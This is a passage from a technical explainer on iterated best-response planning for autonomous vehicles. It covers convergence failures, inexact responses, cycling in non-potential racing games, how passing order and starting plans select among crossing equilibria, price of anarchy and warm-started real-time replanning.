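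Suppose three cars approach the crossing, and any two of them must cross at least two seconds apart. Car 1 prefers to cross at 4.5 seconds, car 2 at 3 and car 3 at 7, with squared costs as before. Their initial plans are to cross at 1, 3 and 6.7 seconds. To go between cars 2 and 3, car 1 would have to cross no earlier than 5 seconds and no later than 4.7, which is impossible. Its best time is therefore 1 second, at a cost of 12.25.

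With τ = 0.5, car 3 moves towards 7 in steps, to 6.9, 6.97 and 6.99, and each sweep removes two thirds of the remaining distance. The gap between cars 2 and 3 stays slightly too small, so car 1 remains at 1. The plans converge to (1, 3, 7), where the gap is exactly four seconds and car 1 could cross at 5 for a cost of 0.25. Car 1's regret is zero in every sweep but 12 at the limit. If τ also goes to zero, car 3 approaches 7 more quickly but never reaches it. Without the penalty, car 3 would move to 7 on its first turn and car 1 would take the gap in the next sweep.

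The same thing can happen on a highway. In Käfer and colleagues' model, a gap between two cars may contain only one permitted position, such as the 100-metre mark between cars at 90 and 110 m. If the rear car is one centimetre further forward, no position in the gap is permitted, and the nearest permitted one is about 20 metres away.

Sagratella calls the continuity assumption very strong for games with whole-number choices, and his example of two players sharing two units of room violates it too. In practice, violating it does limited harm because a computer stops after finitely many sweeps. It might stop with car 3 at 6.999, and car 1 has no better option at that profile. The threshold rule doesn't need the assumption because it checks every car's regret at the profile where the loop stops, rather than at a limit.

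### When the best responses are inexact

The theorems so far require exact solutions. Käfer and colleagues state one for cars that solve their problems only approximately, as their own planner does when its relaxation is loose. It has three conditions:

- The game has an exact potential, which is bounded below.
- The set of feasible profiles is non-empty, closed and bounded.
- Every plan that a car computes on its turn costs at most ε̄ more than its best response.

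The conclusion concerns xᵏ, the profile after k sweeps, and rᵢ(xᵏ), the regret of car i at that profile. In the limit, no car's regret exceeds ε̄:

lim sup maxᵢ rᵢ(xᵏ) ≤ ε̄ as k → ∞

Powell's example satisfies all three conditions. Its potential is never below −57, each number lies between −10 and 10, and the players' responses are exact, so ε̄ = 0. The theorem therefore implies that all regrets vanish. But after every sweep the profile is close to (1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, −1), where player 2 could lower its objective by 5, so the theorem is false as stated.

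The proof considers regret at the wrong time. It supposes that a car's regret on its own turn exceeds ε̄ by some amount η in infinitely many sweeps. Each of those turns would lower P by at least η, so P would fall without limit, which is impossible. This argument applies to each car's regret just before it moves, but the theorem is about the regret of all cars at the end of the sweep, after other cars have moved. In Powell's example, player 2's regret is almost zero on its own turn and close to 5 two turns later.

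In Käfer and colleagues' highway game, unlike Powell's example, each car's cost depends only on its own plan, but the same problem occurs. Suppose the middle of three lanes is blocked ahead. Cars 1 and 3 must go round on the left or the right, at equal cost. Car 2, behind them, can pass only if both choose the same side. The sweep starts with cars 1 and 3 on the left. Car 1 switches to the right, which is an equally good response, so both sides are occupied on car 2's turn. Car 3 then switches to the right too, which frees the left, but car 2's turn is over. If cars 1 and 3 keep switching this way, car 2 has a better plan available after every sweep, but never on its own turn.

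This cycle depends on exact ties, so a rule that each car keeps its current plan unless another is better would prevent it. The rule would not prevent Powell's cycle, because every jump there slightly improves the objective.

Inexact responses cause a second difficulty, because a car that already has its best plan may replace it with one whose cost is up to ε̄ higher, which raises P. The proof assumes that a fall of η on one car's turn lowers P by η over the whole sweep, but the other cars' errors can cancel it. This can happen with only two cars at the original crossing. Suppose they start at (4, 6.2), car 1 replans first, and the permitted error is 0.25.

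| Sweep | Car 1 | Error | Car 2 | Error | P after the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | | 6.2 | | 1.49 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.17 | 6.1 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.19 | 6.2 | 0.24 | 1.49 |

After three sweeps the cars are back where they started, and they can repeat the cycle forever. Every error is within the limit of 0.25, but after every third sweep car 1 has a regret of 0.36. Car 1 moves next, so this is also its regret on its own turn.

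Both problems disappear if a car adopts a newly computed plan only when it lowers the car's cost by at least ε. The plans then eventually stop changing, and each car takes a turn at the same final profile without finding a plan that saves ε or more. Since its solver may have missed the best plan by up to ε̄, each car's regret is below ε + ε̄. In the table above, car 1 would move to 4.2 in the first sweep and the loop would stop there.

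Sagratella ran Powell's example with ε = 0.001 from the starting point (−1.01, 1.005, −1.0025). The first three turns are the same as before. On the fourth, player 1 could save only about 0.0006, which is less than ε, so it keeps its number. Because player 1 has not moved, player 2 can still gain by switching from −1.0006 to 2.0008, which lowers P from 1.0013 to −4.0047. After 20 turns the players are at (10, 10, 10), an exact equilibrium. By contrast, a loop that stops when P changes by less than 0.001 during a sweep, like Käfer and colleagues' algorithm, would stop after the third sweep, when player 2 could still save about 5.

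*Proximal-like algorithms for equilibrium seeking in mixed-integer Nash equilibrium problems* (Fabiani, Franci and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that also covers inexact responses. The method combines a penalty that goes to zero with a rule that a player keeps its current plan if that plan is already within the permitted error. This rule, which the 2026 algorithm lacks, ensures that P never rises. If the permitted error shrinks towards ε, the theorem gives an ε-equilibrium in the limit. It applies to games with an exact potential and whole-number choices, but each player's options must not depend on what the others choose, so it does not cover cars that must keep a minimum gap from each other. In tests on 50 random instances of a market with 20 firms that each produced 100 goods, the exact version converged in fewer than 30 sweeps on average, and the inexact version needed a few more.

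Käfer and colleagues' simulated cars may have reached an equilibrium despite the gap in the proof. The steady fall of P in their 100 random scenarios doesn't establish that they did, because P also falls in every sweep of Powell's example.

### Cars that want opposite things

Without a potential, the procedure can fail in a simpler way. Imagine two racing cars, one behind the other, and let x₁ and x₂ be their sideways distances from the middle of the track, positive to the left. Their costs are

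J₁ = ½x₁² − a·x₁x₂ and J₂ = ½x₂² − b·x₁x₂

Each car's cost rises with its distance from the middle and also depends on the other car's position. The best responses are x₁ = a·x₂ and x₂ = b·x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the cars' positions relative to the middle. The profile (0, 0) is an equilibrium. In each sweep, car 1 updates and then car 2 does, which multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by ab.

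| a | b | ab | x₂ at the start and after each sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1, 0.25, 0.06, 0.02, … |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1, −2, 4, −8, … |

The plans converge if ab lies between −1 and 1. At ab = −1 they alternate forever, and below −1 they move further apart with every sweep until they reach the edge of the track.

If a and b have the same sign, rescaling the costs gives a potential. The procedure can still diverge when ab is greater than 1, since the potential then has no minimum. If the signs are opposite, no rescaling gives a potential. With a positive and b negative, car 1's best response is to be on the same side of the track as car 2, while car 2's is to be on the other side. This happens when car 1 is ahead and blocking, and car 2 is behind and trying to pass.

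With a = 1 and b = −1, the cars cycle through the profiles (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each turn lowers the moving car's cost by 2 and raises the other car's cost by 2. A potential would have to fall on every turn and still return to its starting value after four turns, so no potential exists. A threshold below 2 doesn't stop the cycle, because the moving car's cost always falls by 2.

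Game theorists have long known about such cycles. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces them to a game by Lloyd Shapley and a simpler one by James Jordan with three players who have two options each.

A more general condition guarantees convergence without a potential. Suppose that when the other cars change their plans, each car's best response changes by at most q times the largest of those changes, where q < 1 is the same for every car. Each sweep then reduces the largest deviation from equilibrium to at most q times its previous value. This process, called a contraction, leads to the same equilibrium whatever plans the cars start with.

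This condition rarely holds for cars that share a gap. At the crossing, a small shift by car 2 can make car 1 switch the passing order and change its time by several seconds. Even with a fixed order, a car that must stay exactly two seconds from the other has to match every change in the other's time, so q is 1. The crossing game also has many equilibria, while a contraction allows only one. The cars still settle in this game because it has a potential.

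When ab is negative, a penalty on changing plan can restore convergence, but it has to be large enough. If both cars pay τ times the squared distance they move, the two-car game converges exactly when

−(1 + 4τ)² < ab < 1

When ab = −1, any positive penalty weight τ is enough to make the procedure converge. When a = 10 and b = −10, τ must exceed 2.25. When ab is greater than 1, no value of τ makes it converge.

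*ADMM-type Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Hilbert Spaces*, by Börgens and Kanzow (2019), includes a test with these values of a and b. Their method is a variant of iterated best response that moves the shared constraint into the players' objectives, using a multiplier that it updates after each sweep. They kept the first player's penalty weight at 0.01 and varied the second player's. The procedure converged only when the second weight was above about 32, while their theorem requires more than 100. Because large weights make the players' strategies change more slowly, they also propose starting with a small weight and raising it whenever the remaining error has not fallen by a set factor. In a potential game with non-convex problems, the weight has to decrease over time instead, so the kind of game must be known before choosing a rule.

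Another common change is damping, where a player moves only part of the way to its best response. *CorleoneGame* (2026), a software library of games from biology, uses steps between 15% and 100% of the full distance and describes damping as a heuristic without a general guarantee of convergence. For the quadratic costs above, damping is equivalent to the penalty. Damping is riskier when cars must choose a passing order. If car 1 is at 7.5, car 2 is at 5.5 and car 1's best response is 3.5, then half a step takes car 1 to 5.5, where it collides with car 2. A penalty avoids this because the car still chooses only among feasible plans.

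In one of the library's games, players with tight shared limits drifted along a continuous family of equilibria instead of settling at one. The crossing also has a continuous family of equilibria, from (3.5, 5.5) to (5, 7), but exact best responses don't move the cars along it.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. With ab = 0.99, reducing a deviation to a tenth of its initial size takes about 230 sweeps. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026) describes slow convergence as typical of standard iterated best response and points to a faster variant, in which each player also accounts for how its plan affects the others' constraints.

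### How often it fails in tests

The main alternative is a joint solver, which works on the optimality conditions of all the cars at once. *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated race between two cars on a quarter-circle track. The cars started within 0.7 m of each other and planned half a second ahead, in ten steps. Both methods ran from the same 1,200 starting positions.

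| | Iterated best response | Joint solver (DG-SQP) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Median time | 0.24 s | 0.70 s |
| 95% of runs finished within | 0.84 s | 7.34 s |
| Median number of iterations | 2 | 19 |
| Plans that violated the safety distance | 8.39% | 0.81% |

The times are for successful runs. Iterated best response failed less often and was faster than the joint solver, but its plans violated the safety distance ten times as often. If the violation rates are also for successful runs, iterated best response produced a safe plan from about 81% of the starting positions, and the joint solver from about 61%. When two cars take turns, the last car to plan can always be held to the full distance, so the violations presumably come from the numerical solver used in each turn. The failure counts do not separate cycles from turns in which that solver found no plan.

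The race is also a favourable case for the procedure. Car 1's cost includes car 2's progress along the track, but car 1 cannot change that progress while car 2's plan is fixed, so this term does not affect car 1's best response. If car 2's cost has the same form, the game has an exact potential, and with two players even the plain procedure has been proved to converge when responses are exact. A cost that rewarded the leading car for blocking would be a harder test.

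Joint solvers can also cycle. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach to the Solution of Open-Loop Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2022) compares DG-SQP with an older joint solver, ALGAMES, on simulated races. ALGAMES diverged in 68.1% of its failures. DG-SQP mostly failed by reaching its limit of 50 iterations, often while its plans oscillated. Most of these unfinished plans satisfied the constraints to within a small tolerance, unlike those of ALGAMES.

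## Which outcome the procedure reaches: who goes first and who bears the cost

Even two cars at one crossing have infinitely many equilibria, which differ in who goes first and how much time each car loses. A proof that the procedure converges therefore does not establish which equilibrium it reaches.

### All the equilibria at the crossing

In every equilibrium the gap is exactly two seconds. If it were longer, each car could shift its time slightly in either direction, so each would already have to be at its preferred time. But the preferred times, 5 and 5.5, are only half a second apart.

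If car 1 goes first, t₂ = t₁ + 2. Car 1 must not gain by crossing slightly earlier, so t₁ ≤ 5, and car 2 must not gain by crossing slightly later, so t₂ ≥ 5.5. The equilibria (t₁, t₂) therefore run from (3.5, 5.5) to (5, 7). In this range, neither car gains by changing the passing order either.

If car 2 goes first, t₁ = t₂ + 2, and the equilibria run from t₂ = 3.5 to t₂ = 5. Outside this range, one of the cars would do better by changing the order. At (7, 5), car 1 has a cost of 4 and would have the same cost if it crossed at 3, ahead of car 2, so it would do better to go ahead if car 2 crossed any later. At (5.5, 3.5), car 2 would do equally well by waiting until 7.5.

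| Equilibrium | First to cross | Cost of car 1 | Cost of car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | Car 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (4.25, 6.25) | Car 1 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| (3.5, 5.5) | Car 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (5.5, 3.5) | Car 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| (6.25, 4.25) | Car 2 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 3.125 |
| (7, 5) | Car 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

The highest total is about 3.8 times the lowest because the passing order changes how much time the cars must give up. Car 1's preferred time is half a second earlier than car 2's, so to create the gap the cars together have to give up 1.5 seconds if car 1 goes first and 2.5 seconds if car 2 does. The passing order determines how much time they lose in total, and the exact crossing times determine how they divide the loss.

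For every equilibrium with car 2 first, there is one with car 1 first in which each car loses half a second less. But neither car can reach it by changing only its own crossing time. At (6.25, 4.25), car 1 would have to cross at 2.25 to get ahead of car 2, which would raise its cost from 1.56 to 7.56.

### How the starting plans and the turns select an outcome

Starting from (4, 8), the cars end at (5, 7) if car 1 replans first and at the lower-cost outcome (4, 6) if car 2 does. The starting gap is two seconds longer than necessary, and the first car to replan takes as much of this slack as it can use. Car 1 needs only one second to reach its preferred time, so it leaves the other second for car 2. Car 2 can use both seconds, so it leaves none for car 1 when it replans first.

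The starting plans can affect the outcome more than the order of turns. In the next table, car 1 replans first and car 2's announced crossing time varies. The crossing time in car 1's starting plan has no effect because car 1 replaces it immediately.

| Car 2 starts at | Cars settle at | Cost of car 1 | Cost of car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (5, 7) | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | (4, 6) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
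| 5.1 | (3.5, 5.5) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 4.9 | (6.9, 4.9) | 3.61 | 0.36 | 3.97 |
| 4 | (6, 4) | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 3.2 | (5, 7) | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Changing a provisional plan from 5.1 to 4.9 seconds reverses the passing order and raises the total cost by more than 75%. Announcing an early time doesn't always help car 2. If it starts at 3.2, car 1 moves to 5.2, close to its preferred time. Waiting until 7.2 then has a lower cost for car 2 than crossing at 3.2, so car 2 lets car 1 go first, and the cars end at (5, 7).

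### Why no car gives way

At (5, 7), if car 1 crossed a tenth of a second earlier, its cost would rise by only 0.01 and car 2 could lower its own cost by 0.29. But car 1 stays at 5 because its cost function contains only its own crossing time.

The same holds in any game where each player optimizes only its own objective under a hard shared constraint. When a car makes room, its own plan gets worse and only the other car benefits. The procedure therefore never moves a car further from its preferred plan unless the other car's current plan forces it to.

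*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) describes a similar effect in leader–follower (Stackelberg) games, where one car commits to a plan before the other responds. If costs are private and the leader commits to a whole trajectory, the leader ignores the collision constraint and the follower has to adapt. In the paper's example, a slow car cuts in front of a fast one because the slow car is the leader. At the crossing, car 1 as leader would choose 5 and car 2 would follow at 7. Iterated best response can reach the same outcome without a designated leader.

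### Sharing the constraint's multiplier

One way to divide the loss uses Lagrange multipliers. A car's multiplier for the gap is the rate at which its cost would fall if the required gap were slightly shorter. With car 1 first, the multipliers are

σ₁ = 2(5 − t₁) and σ₂ = 2(t₂ − 5.5)

At (5, 7), car 1's multiplier is 0 and car 2's is 3, so only car 2 bears the cost of the gap. In 1965, J. B. Rosen proposed looking for the normalized equilibrium, at which all players have the same multiplier for a shared constraint. Setting σ₁ = σ₂ with t₂ = t₁ + 2 gives (4.25, 6.25), where both multipliers are 1.5.

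This is also the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. If car 1 crossed slightly earlier, its cost would rise exactly as fast as car 2's would fall, so the total would not fall. Dreves and Gerdts prove more generally that, for cars whose motion follows differential equations, normalized equilibria are the solutions of a single optimal control problem, which ordinary software can solve.

Rosen proved that exactly one normalized equilibrium exists under certain conditions, including a convex feasible set, but the crossing does not meet these conditions. The multipliers are also equal at (6.25, 4.25), where car 2 goes first and each multiplier is 2.5. Requiring equal multipliers therefore determines how the cars split the loss within a given passing order, but not which car goes first.

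Iterated best response has no step that equalises the multipliers, so it stops at (4.25, 6.25) only if the starting plans lead there, for example if car 2 starts at 6.25 and car 1 replans first. Solvers that plan for all the cars jointly can enforce equality by giving every player the same collision multipliers, as Le Cleac’h and colleagues do.

#### Unequal shares

Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, let the multipliers differ by chosen factors. If σ₁ and σ₂ must be in the ratio α to 1 − α, the solution with car 1 first is

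t₁ = 5 − 1.5α and t₂ = 7 − 1.5α

As α goes from 0 to 1, this formula gives every equilibrium with that passing order. At α = ½ it gives the normalized equilibrium. Near α = 0, car 1 gets nearly the outcome it would get as a leader, and near α = 1, car 2 gets its preferred time. Pustilnik and Borrelli interpret the factors as relative aggressiveness, since a car with a smaller factor gives up less.

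They derive the same pattern in a game where two players minimise (x − 1)² and (y − ½)² subject to x + y ≤ 1. They also suggest choosing the factors that minimise the total cost, but an arithmetic slip leads them to report the minimum at (½, ½), where the total is 0.25. The total is only 0.125 at the normalized equilibrium, (¾, ¼).

In general, though, a normalized equilibrium need not have a low total cost. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli, 2025) gives an example with three racing cars on two lanes. Cars 1 and 2 race each other in separate lanes. Car 3 is just ahead of car 2 in the same lane and wants car 1 to win. Car 3 starts at 0.75 and could keep car 2 from getting any further than that by standing still. In the normalized equilibrium, car 3 instead drives forward to 1.125 with car 2 right behind it, which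 uses effort and helps car 2.

Both outcomes are equilibria. Car 3 can't brake alone once car 2 plans to reach 1.125, because car 2 would hit it. The problem is that the multipliers compare only how much cars 2 and 3 would each gain from changing their own positions, and leave out the harm that car 2's progress does to cars 1 and 3. This harm doesn't arise when every cost is private, as at the crossing.

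Pustilnik and Borrelli also varied one car's factor in a simulated race between two cars. The trajectories changed gradually on a straight track, but on a curved track they jumped at one value, where the other car took the inside of the bend. So a factor meant to adjust how much a car concedes can also decide which car goes first.

### Which comparison is fair

The apparent fairness of the equilibrium (4.25, 6.25), where each car shifts 0.75 seconds from its preferred time, depends on the units of the cost functions. If car 1's cost is doubled to 2(t₁ − 5)², its best responses and the set of equilibria stay the same, but the normalized equilibrium moves to (4.5, 6.5). Car 1 then shifts by 0.5 seconds and car 2 by 1 second. Multiplying car 1's original cost by 10 instead would reduce its shift to about 0.14 seconds.

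Adding up the cars' costs or equating their multipliers assumes that a unit of cost means the same for every car. If manufacturers set their own cost functions, each then has a reason to overstate the cost of delay. This exaggeration does not affect iterated best response, which never compares one car's cost with another's. Which car loses time depends instead on the starting plans and the order of turns, and there is no more reason to consider that fair.

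### Searching each passing order separately

Since the passing order matters most, a planner can solve the problem once per order and compare the results. At the crossing, the lowest total is 1.125 with car 1 first and 3.125 with car 2 first, so the planner chooses (4.25, 6.25). Running iterated best response once per order would find an equilibrium for each order, but it might not be the one with the lowest total. With car 1 first, for example, it could reach (5, 7) instead of (4.25, 6.25).

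Khayyat and colleagues use their passing-order variables to search all the orders in a single mixed-integer program that minimises the sum of all costs. With private costs, this sum is a potential function, so its global minimum is an equilibrium. In one of their roundabout scenes, four vehicles have three conflicting pairs, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations of passing orders. Finding the best combination took about as long as solving for one fixed order.

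This approach also helps vehicles that compute separately. If each finds the global minimum of the same problem, they all get the same passing order, whereas local searches might leave two cars assuming different equilibria. Khayyat and colleagues note that exact ties could still cause disagreement but would be rare. At the crossing, the cars would tie if both preferred the same time.

The search needs every car's cost function. The number of combinations can also grow very quickly, so Imran and colleagues solve the game only for a few promising ones, which they select by path length, smoothness and crowding. They score the combinations using rough paths around stationary robots, so the filter may discard the one that would have given the best equilibrium.

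### Choosing the order in which vehicles plan

A traffic controller may prefer to decide only the order in which the vehicles plan and leave the planning to them. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) presents Branch and Play, a method that looks for the order with the lowest total cost. Under a given order, the vehicles plan as in prioritised planning.

The method builds rankings one vehicle at a time:

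1. It fixes the first few places in the ranking and lets the remaining vehicles ignore one another.
2. The total cost of these plans is a lower bound for every ranking that begins in this way, because avoiding more vehicles can only raise the cost.
3. If the bound exceeds the cost of a solution that the method has already found, it drops all those rankings.
4. If the remaining vehicles do not collide anyway, their order makes no difference, and the plans are already a solution.

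In the worst case, the method still has to look at all N! rankings. The lower bound in step 2 requires the best possible plan for each vehicle. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues used a fast local solver, which can miss the best plan, and they adjusted the bounds by hand. They acknowledge that this may discard some good rankings.

They simulated aircraft on collision courses, with 100 random starting positions for each number of aircraft. The results for six aircraft were as follows.

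| Rule | Mean total cost | Mean time until the last arrival | Runs longer than 55 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and Play | 2.00 | 22.2 s | 2% |
| First come, first served | 2.43 | 31.8 s | 9% |
| Random ranking | 2.55 | 33.6 s | 20% |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium, no ranking | 8.73 | 50.9 s | 96% |

First come, first served did barely better than a random ranking, and with four or five aircraft it did slightly worse. With private costs and a hard constraint, a successful planning pass produces a Nash equilibrium whatever the ranking, so the poor figures in the last row probably reflect the particular approximation used rather than Nash equilibria in general. That approximation discourages collisions with a penalty and has no way to choose among equilibria.

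There is also no ranking that can produce a compromise in which both cars give way a little, because the top-ranked car never gives way. At the crossing, both rankings therefore have twice the minimum cost.

Hu and colleagues also tried their method with four miniature trucks at a model roundabout. The method made a truck already in the roundabout yield to two trucks about to enter. This goes against normal traffic rules, but otherwise both entering trucks would have had to wait. A few seconds later, when the truck that had yielded was at the back of the line, the method gave it the highest priority so that it would not fall further behind.

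If one company owns all the trucks, it makes sense to delay one of them for the benefit of the fleet. Drivers of unrelated cars might object to being delayed, especially if they had the right of way. Hu and colleagues note that the same search can use other objectives, such as a weighted sum of costs or the cost of the vehicle that fares worst. At the crossing, the second objective would score the two rankings equally, since each leaves one car with a cost of 2.25 and the other with none.

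### Counting the effect on the other car

A designer can also change what each car minimises on its turn, instead of choosing among finished outcomes, an idea that comes from racing. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) considers two drones, each with the objective of being further ahead than the other. Ordinary iterated best response holds the rival's plan fixed, so each drone ignores the rival's progress and flies as fast as it can. It never tries to block, although blocking would slow the rival down through the minimum-distance constraint.

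Spica and colleagues therefore let drone i maximise

sᵢ(θᵢ) − α·sⱼ*(θᵢ)

where θᵢ is its plan and sᵢ its progress along the track. The term sⱼ*(θᵢ) is the progress that the rival could achieve by responding optimally, and α sets how aggressively the drone flies. There is no simple formula for sⱼ*, but the rival's multiplier gives its slope, and the planner already knows the multiplier from the rival's last turn. If the distance constraint does not restrict the rival, the multiplier is zero and the extra term disappears. Otherwise, the drone gains by moving into the rival's way.

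For road traffic, the sign can be reversed, so that a car counts the other's cost as a cost of its own. Suppose the cars are at (5, 7), where car 2's multiplier is 3. If car 1 gives car 2's cost a weight w, it minimises

(t₁ − 5)² + 3w·t₁

With w = 1, car 1 moves to 3.5. Car 2, which still minimizes only its own cost, moves to 5.5 and stays there. Car 1 has now given up the full 1.5 seconds, which is too much, and the total cost is still 2.25. The slope of 3 was correct only at the starting point, because car 2's gain from each further tenth of a second shrinks as it approaches its preferred time. Once car 2 has moved up, car 1 can't move back because the gap is already at its minimum.

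A penalty on changing plans, like the one that prevents cycling, also prevents this overshoot. If we add τ times the squared change to car 1's cost, the car moves from 5 to 4.25 when τ = 1, and the cars settle at (4.25, 6.25). With a larger τ, they approach the same point in smaller steps. Courtesy of this kind can lead the loop to the lowest total cost for the given passing order, but it can't correct the order, because the multiplier describes only small changes.

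Spica and colleagues prove that if both drones have the same distance constraint and the procedure converges, the result satisfies the necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium. At the crossing, this can fail when cars try to obstruct each other. If each car gives a weight of 0.2 to raising the other's cost, the cars can remain at (5.2, 7.2). Car 1 could lower its own cost by crossing at 5, but it stays at 5.2 because moving would let car 2 cross sooner. The theorem would also need to require that a car's incentive to obstruct the other never outweighs its own incentive to move away. Courtesy doesn't cause this problem, because it only pushes a car away from the other, as the constraint does.

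Their planner replans 20 times a second, running a fixed number of iterations each time rather than waiting for convergence. It updates the drone's own plan last, which ensures that this plan satisfies its constraints. Spica and colleagues point out that overtaking on the left and on the right can be separate equilibria, so multiple outcomes remain possible even with the extra term.

### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

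None of these methods is necessary if every equilibrium is good enough. Game theorists measure this with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. At the crossing, the price of anarchy is 4.25 / 1.125, or about 3.8.

Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, derive an upper limit for a class of driving games by treating them as congestion games. They divide the road into small cells and time into steps. A trajectory uses certain cells at certain times, and the cost of using a cell rises with the number of cars in it. To represent cars that come close without touching, they add copies of the grid in which each car takes up a progressively larger area, so two cars overlap in more copies as they approach each other.

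If the cost of a cell grows linearly with the number of cars using it, the price of anarchy is at most 2.5, meaning that the total cost of any equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total.

1. At the equilibrium, no car can gain by switching alone to the plan it would have in the best outcome. Adding this up over all the cars shows that C is no larger than the sum of what the cars would pay after their separate switches.
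2. A single switch adds at most one car to any cell. For linear costs, this limits the sum to (5/3)C* + (1/3)C.
3. So C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C, which rearranges to C ≤ 2.5C*.

The same method gives a limit of about 9.6 for quadratic costs. Zanardi and colleagues expect low-degree costs to be realistic, because the usual proximity costs grow linearly with the number of nearby cars.

They then tighten the limit for cars that also have personal costs, such as time and comfort. If every car's personal cost is at least a times its proximity cost, both in equilibrium and in the best outcome, the limit for linear costs becomes

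(5 + 3a) / (2 + 3a)

This is 1.6 for a = 1 and about 1.4 for a = 2. As a grows, the cars affect one another less, and the limit approaches 1.

#### Why the limit does not cover hard constraints

The crossing exceeds 2.5 because step 1 fails there. At the equilibrium (7, 5), car 1 would have to switch from 7 to 4.25, its time in the best outcome, while car 2 stays at 5. The gap would then be only 0.75 seconds, which the constraint forbids. The equilibrium condition compares a car's plan only with feasible alternatives, so it does not apply to this switch.

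With a hard constraint, an equilibrium may be arbitrarily worse than the best outcome. Suppose car 2 preferred to cross at 6.5 instead of 5.5. The best outcome would then have a total cost of only 0.125, since the preferred times would be half a second short of the required gap. But (7, 5) would still be an equilibrium, with a total cost of 6.25, 50 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as car 2's preferred time approaches 7, where both cars could cross at their preferred times.

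#### What simulations found

Zanardi and colleagues estimated the price of anarchy for two to four simulated cars at an intersection and a merge. They trained driving policies by reinforcement learning instead of using iterated best response, and gave the cars soft proximity costs and a large penalty for crashing. Policies that the cars learned separately represented the equilibria, and a policy trained to control all the cars represented the best outcome.

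| Cars | Intersection | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

Different training runs produced different passing orders, which Zanardi and colleagues call driving cultures, yet the worst run's cost was at most 41% higher than the best. The measured ratios are probably too low, because only five to ten runs per scenario produced stable policies, so the researchers may have missed worse equilibria, and the jointly trained policy may not be optimal. The theoretical limit does not strictly apply to the experiment, because it assumes that cars commit to whole trajectories, whereas the learned policies react to what they observe. For planners with a hard minimum gap, the results suggest that bad equilibria may be uncommon but do not rule them out.

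### Ranking safety above all other costs

Ranking each driver's aims is a third option, between a soft penalty and a hard constraint. In *Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria*, Zanardi, Mion and colleagues (2021) have each driver compare plans by collision cost first and consider personal aims only if the collision costs are equal, so no time saving can justify a collision. They show that, under mild assumptions, these games have socially efficient equilibria. As with ordinary costs, a procedure that improves one plan at a time may not reach them.

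In *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences*, Miller and Mitra note that iterated best response can be slow in such games because each turn usually requires solving a non-convex problem. They define a class of games in which best responses are easier to compute. In *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2025) extend the idea of ranked aims to longer lists and look for generalized Nash equilibria.

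Ranked aims also give a car a best response when no safe plan exists. In the version of the crossing with narrow time windows, car 1 can cross only between 4.8 and 6 seconds and car 2 only between 5 and 6.9. If car 2 plans to cross at 5.5, car 1 has no feasible plan, and ordinary iterated best response can't continue. With ranked aims, car 1 chooses 4.8, which makes the shortfall in the gap as small as possible. Car 2 can then restore the full gap by moving to 6.8, which puts the cars at a safe equilibrium.

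But the result of this repair also depends on the starting plans. If car 2 initially plans to cross at 5, car 1 gets the largest gap by crossing at 6, one second later. Car 2's largest possible gap is then also one second, at 5, so it keeps its plan. Neither car can widen the gap by itself, so the procedure stops with half the required gap, although safe plans exist with car 1 first.

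## Running the procedure inside a moving car

In Fabiani and Grammatico's nine-car test, the best-response loop took about two seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 60 m. A planner that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per cycle, enough for only one of that test's 27 updates. A moving car therefore acts on unfinished solutions and starts each new game from the previous game's plans.

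### A few iterations per cycle

The usual shortcut is a warm start, in which the planner shifts the previous solution by one step and improves it for a fixed number of iterations. If the two cars at the crossing have settled at (5, 7) and driven as planned since, their old plans are still an equilibrium and need no improvement. If car 2 now prefers to cross at 7.2 instead of 5.5, one turn reaches the new equilibrium, (5, 7.2).

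Liu and Liu tested this idea in April 2026 on five simulated cars at an intersection. The cars replanned every 0.24 seconds and looked ten steps, or 2.4 seconds, ahead. Each time, the planner took only two or three Newton steps. A Newton step replaces the cost function with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current plan, then moves to that quadratic's minimum. A variant called Newton–Kantorovich needs less computation because it calculates the curvature once and reuses it. To measure the error, Liu and Liu solved every game with a much slower global solver and compared the resulting controls.

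The errors were small during the first 10 replans and after the 40th, but they grew in between, when the cars were near the middle of the intersection. Liu and Liu explain that while the cars are far apart, each game is almost the same as the last, so the old solution is a good starting point. When the cars are close, the game changes much more between replans, and two or three steps are too few to reach the new solution.

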